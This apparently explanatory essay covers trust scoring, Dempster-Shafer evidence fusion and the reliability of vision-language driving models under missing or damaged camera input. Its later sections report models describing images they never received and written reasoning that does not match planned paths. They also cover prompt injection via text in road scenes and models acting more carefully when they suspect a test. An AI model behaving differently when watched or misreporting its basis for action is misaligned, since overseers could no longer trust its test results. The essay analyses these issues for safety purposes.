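A trust score of 0.5 can mean evenly balanced evidence or no evidence, and only the width of the Beta distribution distinguishes the two. Dempster-Shafer theory represents ignorance directly by letting a source divide its support, called mass, among sets of possibilities as well as single ones.

A camera in fog might assign a mass of 0.6 to "pedestrian", 0.1 to "no pedestrian" and 0.3 to "either". The belief in a pedestrian is then 0.6, the mass that directly supports it. The plausibility is 0.9, the total mass that doesn't contradict it. The true probability should lie between these two values.

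Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying each mass from one with each mass from the other. The product goes to whatever the two sets have in common. If they have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict, and the total conflict is K. The rule discards the conflict and divides everything else by 1 − K so that the masses add up to 1 again:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C) / (1 − K), summed over all B and C whose overlap is A

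If a radar assigns 0.5 to a pedestrian, 0.2 to no pedestrian and 0.3 to either, combining its masses with the camera's gives a K of 0.17. The combined masses are 0.76 for a pedestrian, 0.13 for no pedestrian and 0.11 for either.

The best-known objection is an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor gives a patient a 99% probability of a brain tumour and 1% of meningitis. A second, equally reliable doctor gives 99% to concussion and 1% to meningitis. Meningitis is the only diagnosis both consider possible, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. K is 0.9999, so the rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001, and gives meningitis a probability of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

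The same could happen with two vehicles. If one reports a truck with 99% confidence, the other reports an empty road with 99% confidence, and each assigns the remaining 1% to loose debris, the rule gives debris 100% confidence.

One reply is that the rule is right and the inputs are wrong. The first doctor gave concussion a probability of exactly zero, and the second did the same for a tumour. If both are right to exclude those diagnoses, only meningitis is left, and ordinary probability theory gives the same answer when it starts from the same numbers. A real source is never that reliable. The remedy is to set aside a small part of each source's mass for the chance that the source is wrong, and assign it to "any of the three":

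| | No allowance for error | 1% set aside | 10% set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0% | 49% | 47% |
| Concussion | 0% | 49% | 47% |
| Meningitis | 100% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Any of the three | 0% | 0.5% | 5% |

Setting aside just 1% of the mass removes the absurd result. This reply is convincing, and it shows that the theory is only partly a rival to trust scores, because a vehicle's score could determine how much of its mass to set aside.

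Philippe Smets proposed changing the rule by leaving out the division by 1 − K, so that the conflict stays visible as a sign that the true cause may not be on the list. This suits a vehicle well, because a K of 0.9999 is a clear warning that at least one source is wrong, and the original rule discards that warning.

The dispute also concerned the theory's foundations. In *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Zadeh (1986) described the theory using database tables and conjectured about when evidence can't be combined. In *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Yen (2013) replied with a different model in which the conjecture doesn't restrict Dempster's rule.

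A vehicle can also apply the theory to its own sensors. In *Conceptual design of a trust model for perceptual sensor data*, Halla-aho, Nigussie and Isoaho propose an untested model that does this for four groups of factors: environment, operation, security and technical limits. The model has only two basic options, trust and distrust, so Zadeh's problem can't arise in its original form. If one source gives 99% to trust and another gives 99% to distrust, the rule returns 50% for each.

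### When the vehicle doing the scoring is wrong

Many methods assume that the vehicle doing the scoring has sound data of its own. Hallyburton and Pajic reject this assumption because an attacker or a fault can affect any vehicle. MATE scores every agent by the same rules, but it still needs an uncompromised computer to do the scoring. SABER likewise treats the vehicle that combines the reports as trustworthy. Letting each drone keep its own scores limits the damage from a compromised computer, which can't rewrite the scores on all the others.

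A car with a faulty sensor may wrongly score its neighbours' reports as unreliable. For example, if its estimate of its own heading is off by 2°, it places a pedestrian 50 m away about 1.7 m from the true position. Its neighbours then seem to miss the pedestrian it has detected and to report another one nearby. The misaligned Iranian missile launcher also had a heading error, but a larger one.

If four neighbouring vehicles agree with one another but all contradict the car, the car is more likely to be at fault than they are, unless the four share a weakness. For example, if all four are the same popular model, an attacker could use one flaw to take over all of them. With only one neighbour, the car cannot tell from the disagreement alone which of them is wrong, so slowing down is the safest response.

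Scores based on agreement can make things worse if most vehicles in view send the same false report. For example, if three compromised cars report the same phantom truck to two uncompromised ones, and all five cars start with a score of 0.5, the truck's score rises to 0.56 after one round. The software then scores the compromised cars higher than the other two, which strengthens the false report in the next round. As with the Byzantine bound, the method works only if enough of the participants are uncompromised.

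Starting scores can shift this balance. If the two honest agents are roadside units with a starting score of 0.9 and the three unknown cars start at 0.3, the truck's score falls to 0.40 in the first round. Hallyburton and Pajic recommend using trusted agents this way, but they warn that wrong starting scores can seriously weaken detection, especially where few agents overlap. An attacker who takes over a roadside unit also gains its extra weight.

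Checking what vehicles do, as well as what they report, provides evidence that doesn't depend on a majority. In *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026) simulated a fleet of driverless taxis using real passenger requests from San Francisco. Compromised taxis gave false positions to attract jobs and then never picked up the passengers. Small position errors were hard to detect from location data alone, so the software also tracked completed pickups and expired requests. Removing the taxis it identified as compromised restored stable service.

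A completed pickup is harder to fake than a reported position, but the fleet finds out about a missed pickup only after a passenger has waited for it. A taxi fleet can tolerate a few wasted trips while it learns which vehicles to exclude, but a car approaching a hidden pedestrian has to decide whether to trust a report before it can find out if the report was true.

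## Vision-language models that keep answering when the picture fails

A vision-language model's answers are harder to explain than a vehicle's trust score, which an engineer can trace to the counts behind it. These models learn from large collections of images and text, and they answer written questions about pictures. Researchers now use them to describe road scenes, choose manoeuvres and direct robots. Vision-language-action models also output the path a vehicle should follow.

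### How a learned model weighs its inputs

A vision-language model cuts the picture into small patches, converts the patches and words into lists of numbers, and passes them through a network that mixes them in proportions it recalculates for every input. Training determines how the network calculates those proportions, favouring whatever predicted the right answer in the training data. The model normally has neither the stated variances of a Kalman filter nor a gate.

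A driving model can make little use of its camera when the car's recent motion largely predicts its path. A car moving at a steady 10 m/s will usually be 30 m further along after three seconds, whatever the camera shows. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Impromptu-VLA, a model that receives one forward image and a text description of the car's current state and its last three seconds of motion. Removing the image raised the average error of the predicted path by only 7%, from 31 to 33 cm.

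The camera mattered more in simulated safety scenarios, where the model's choices affected what happened next. Without images, the model's safety score fell by 15%. In one scenario, the car slowed down for a stationary vehicle when it had the image but kept going towards it without the image. But the model had collisions in 77% of the scenarios even with working cameras, so the modest drop partly reflects how little the cameras had helped. With random noise in place of the images, it collided slightly less often, in 74% of the scenarios, but left the drivable area more often.

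Other models depend much more on their sensors. AppleVLM's driving score fell from 59 to 34 without lidar, to 30 without camera images, and to 2.6 with only language input (*AppleVLM*, 2026).

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show which inputs the model used. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted contradictory reasoning into two driving models, with instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate in the same scene. As long as the models had the images or the car's recent motion, their planned paths hardly changed. Such a model could write that the camera is blocked and it should slow down, then plan to continue at the same speed.

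### DriveBench

The main way to find out what a model relies on is to damage or remove an input and compare the answers. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, testing 12 models on DriveBench, a set of 20,498 question-answer pairs. The questions covered what nearby road users were doing, what they would do next, how the car should respond, and how the car was about to move.

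Each model answered questions using clear images, images damaged in 15 different ways, and completely black images. The damage included fog, snow, darkness, water on the lens, motion blur, failed cameras and data transmission errors. People also answered some of the multiple-choice questions. On questions about the car's own movement, the damage lowered people's score from 69.5 to 54.1, while the score of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, went from 45.4 to 44.3.

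The black images gave the more surprising result. This table shows the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about other road users, where guessing would be right about 33% of the time:

| | Clear images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, smaller version | 59% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, larger version | 50% | 50% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55% | 34.5% |
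| Qwen2-VL, larger version | 60% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| People | 93.3% | not tested |

Four of the seven models did about as well without a picture as with one. They could use clues in the questions, which named the camera that had recorded an object and the object's position in the image. For example, a car near the middle of the front camera's view is probably driving straight ahead. The other three models did much worse on black images, as a model that uses its camera should. Two of them scored well below chance, perhaps because they often declined to choose an answer.

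On open-ended questions, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score when given black images. This is partly because another language model graded the answers, and general advice such as keeping a safe distance can earn a good grade in almost any traffic. The experiment shows that a high score is weak evidence of a working camera, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o could have driven without images.

Some models could recognise damaged images if asked, but this ability usually had no effect on their answers unless the user mentioned the damage. One version of LLaVA-1.5 correctly identified the type of bad weather about 70% of the time, but kept answering "going ahead" whatever the conditions. Several other models became less accurate when the questions mentioned the damage, partly because they began to reply that the image didn't allow an answer.

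### Newer models

The problem persisted in models released after DriveBench. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without supplying them. The models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions commonly used in such tests, most did so 90 to 100% of the time. The questions covered medicine, science and general subjects, so the rates may differ for driving.

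In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) tested five smaller models on road scenes. They asked each question twice, once with enough images to answer it and once with essential evidence left out. For example, a single frame can show a car but not whether it is moving. When the evidence was missing, the models should have declined to answer, but they answered in 30 to 71% of cases.

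Accuracy scores alone did not reveal this weakness. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of questions about movement correctly when it had the evidence, but it both did this and declined to answer without the evidence on only 1% of all the movement questions.

Models that choose driving actions from pictures vary just as widely. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) replaced simulated road scenes with blank grey images. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose "stop" all 144 times, a sensible fallback. The much smaller SmolVLM chose the same action as it had for the real picture about 90% of the time.

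Crash rates alone would not have shown the difference, because a model that nearly always slows down can look safe while ignoring the camera. In the same simulator, a program that always chose "slow" crashed in 3% of runs without using any images. A conventional program that knew the true positions of the other vehicles crashed in 37.5%, though de Curtò and colleagues call it a weak reference because it drove too fast by default.

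At least one of the newest frontier models can use a camera well enough to drive slowly. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four general models steered a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park, with up to three attempts each. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point. This is progress, since a model could hardly steer a car round such a course without using the pictures. But the cameras were working, so the result doesn't show what Astra would do if they failed.

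### When two inputs disagree

A model is more likely to get two usable inputs that conflict than to get no picture at all. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) tested models on images with false captions, such as a dog labelled as a cat, and asked what the image showed or what the caption said. Models often reported one source regardless of which one the question was about. Some favoured the image and others the text, so an engineer who replaces one model with another may reverse the system's preference without noticing.

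The researchers found parts of the network that shift this preference, and they improved the answers by manipulating some of them. This suggests that learned weighting can be at least partly inspected, although finding those parts takes far more work than reading a variance from a settings file.

Driving models have a similar conflict between the camera and the car's record of its own motion. *EgoDyn-Bench* (2026) reports that models given motion data bypass the images when reasoning about how the car is moving. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier research in which planning software barely responded to severe image damage but reacted strongly to altered speed readings. Relying on a good speedometer is reasonable, but it makes false readings more dangerous and doesn't help the car detect pedestrians.

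Choosing between cameras and lidar is harder because neither is always better. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared conventional camera and lidar detectors on about 400,000 labelled objects. The better sensor depended mainly on the type of object, not its distance, and lidar had no advantage for small objects even at close range. A learned model can represent this pattern, unlike a single fixed variance for each sensor. This is a good argument for learned weighting, provided the training data include the conditions the car will meet.

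Passing a disagreement to a language model as text doesn't necessarily resolve it. In a case from *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026), sensors disagreed about the type of vehicle ahead, and the language model tended to give hedged answers. When a separate program merged the reports first, it produced one answer, a van, and kept a record of the disagreement. It also kept the detection of a pedestrian that only one sensor had picked up, and the system recommended slowing down. Merging made the answer clearer, but not necessarily more accurate. The hedged answers arguably described the evidence fairly, and the type of vehicle matters less than whether the car brakes for it.

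A driving model could also mistake a message on a poster for an instruction, because it has to read road signs and processes words in the picture in the same network as words from its operator. The caption experiments don't measure this risk, since a false caption describes something rather than giving a command. Developers do test a related risk, whether software agents obey instructions hidden in the material they read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls the model the company's most robust yet on one external test of this kind. The card's own tests cover coding, computer use and web browsing, so they are only indirect evidence about road scenes.

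### Confidence, training and a separate monitor

If a model's confidence fell whenever its images got worse, other software could use that confidence much like a sensor's variance. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested this with glare, fog, motion blur and a partly covered lens in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. On one set of questions, glare reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42% to 30%, while the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 50 to 63 percentage points. If the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply that its average confidence stayed at about 92 or 93%. A Kalman filter becomes overconfident in the same way when a sensor deteriorates and the software keeps using the old variance.

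Calibration is meant to correct this, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Mammen and colleagues therefore also measured how often a correct answer received a better confidence score than a wrong one. On questions from French driving theory tests, all five models scored between 49 and 57%, where 50% is chance. They included Alpamayo-1.5, which Nvidia designed for driving.

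They also tried a method that increases a model's attention to the most relevant parts of an image. On clear images, it raised Alpamayo's accuracy by 7.4 points on the theory questions but lowered it by 4.1 points on questions about distances and directions. Increasing attention to a single image can't add information about movement that the image doesn't contain.

Training on incomplete evidence has given better results. Nguyen and colleagues trained two of their five models on pairs of complete and incomplete scenes, where the correct response to an incomplete scene was to decline to answer. After training, Gemma-4-12B answered in under 1% of incomplete scenes, down from 30%, and Qwen3-VL-8B in under 2%, down from 51%. Both also became more accurate when they had enough evidence, so they weren't just refusing everything.

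The test and training scenes came from different drives in the same collection. The test scenes were missing some evidence, but their remaining images weren't blurred or darkened. A model that has learned to decline when an earlier frame is missing won't necessarily decline when the sun blinds the camera. Training it to do so would need examples of glare, fog and failed cameras, including combinations of them.

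Another approach is to replace the missing input. *DepthVision* (2025) describes a system that creates camera-like images from lidar data and combines them with the real images when the camera is degraded or unavailable. This can restore the shapes of nearby objects, but lidar doesn't measure the colour of a traffic light. Any colour in the artificial image must come from the camera or from what the software learned in training, so the system should mark it as uncertain.

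Ordinary software can also check the camera before the model answers, using a few lines of code to detect a black frame or a frozen picture. DriveBench suggests that telling a model about the damage often makes it more cautious, but *CausalDriveBench* gives reason to doubt that a written warning would always change the path. The checking software should therefore be able to slow the car without relying on the model.

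A subtler check would monitor the model's internal activity. *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that answering without an image leaves a detectable pattern there, which could serve as a warning even if the answer looks normal. The check would still need testing on damaged images, such as foggy ones, because the reported pattern comes from missing images.

De Curtò and colleagues recommend giving vision-language models a limited role and leaving measurement and steering to conventional software. In their simulator, a conventional program measured the distance to the vehicle ahead with an average error of 9 cm, while six vision-language models using the same pictures had average errors of 6 to 54 m. The models also handled left and right badly. When the researchers mirrored the scenes, "left" decisions should have become "right", but none of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 50 "left" decisions did.

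Two of the models were nevertheless good at recognising that something was too close. The researchers gave each model the original picture and its mirror image, which produced four votes on whether there was a hazard. Two votes for a hazard were enough to report it. On 272 pictures not used to choose the models or the threshold, this method was right about 95% of the time, giving hazards and clear roads equal weight. Leaving two-two ties to a conventional controller raised the figure to 97% on the remaining 82% of pictures.

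This is a sensible use of disagreement, but all four votes depend on one camera, so an independent check would need another sensor, such as radar. The conventional software achieved its 9 cm accuracy on simple computer graphics, and real streets would be much harder to measure.

### Suspecting that a real scene is a test

The opposite error is to treat a real situation as fake. Frontier models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably in a staged test, which developers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the rate as significant. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The article also reports that Anthropic says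 this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and advises readers to consider its findings on evaluation awareness too.

None of these documents contains evidence that such a suspicion has affected a deployed vehicle or weapon. The more immediate concern is that a model might behave more carefully when it recognises a test, making the results too optimistic.

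Emergencies would be especially easy to mistake for tests, because they are common in testing and rare on the road. Suppose a driving model processes a million scenes, of which 10,000 are tests, and a child runs into the road in half of the tests but in only one in 10,000 real scenes. That makes 5,000 test scenes with a child and 99 real ones, so whenever a child ran into the road, a well-calibrated estimate of the chance that the scene was a test would be about 98%. The model should still brake every time, because braking in a test does no harm.
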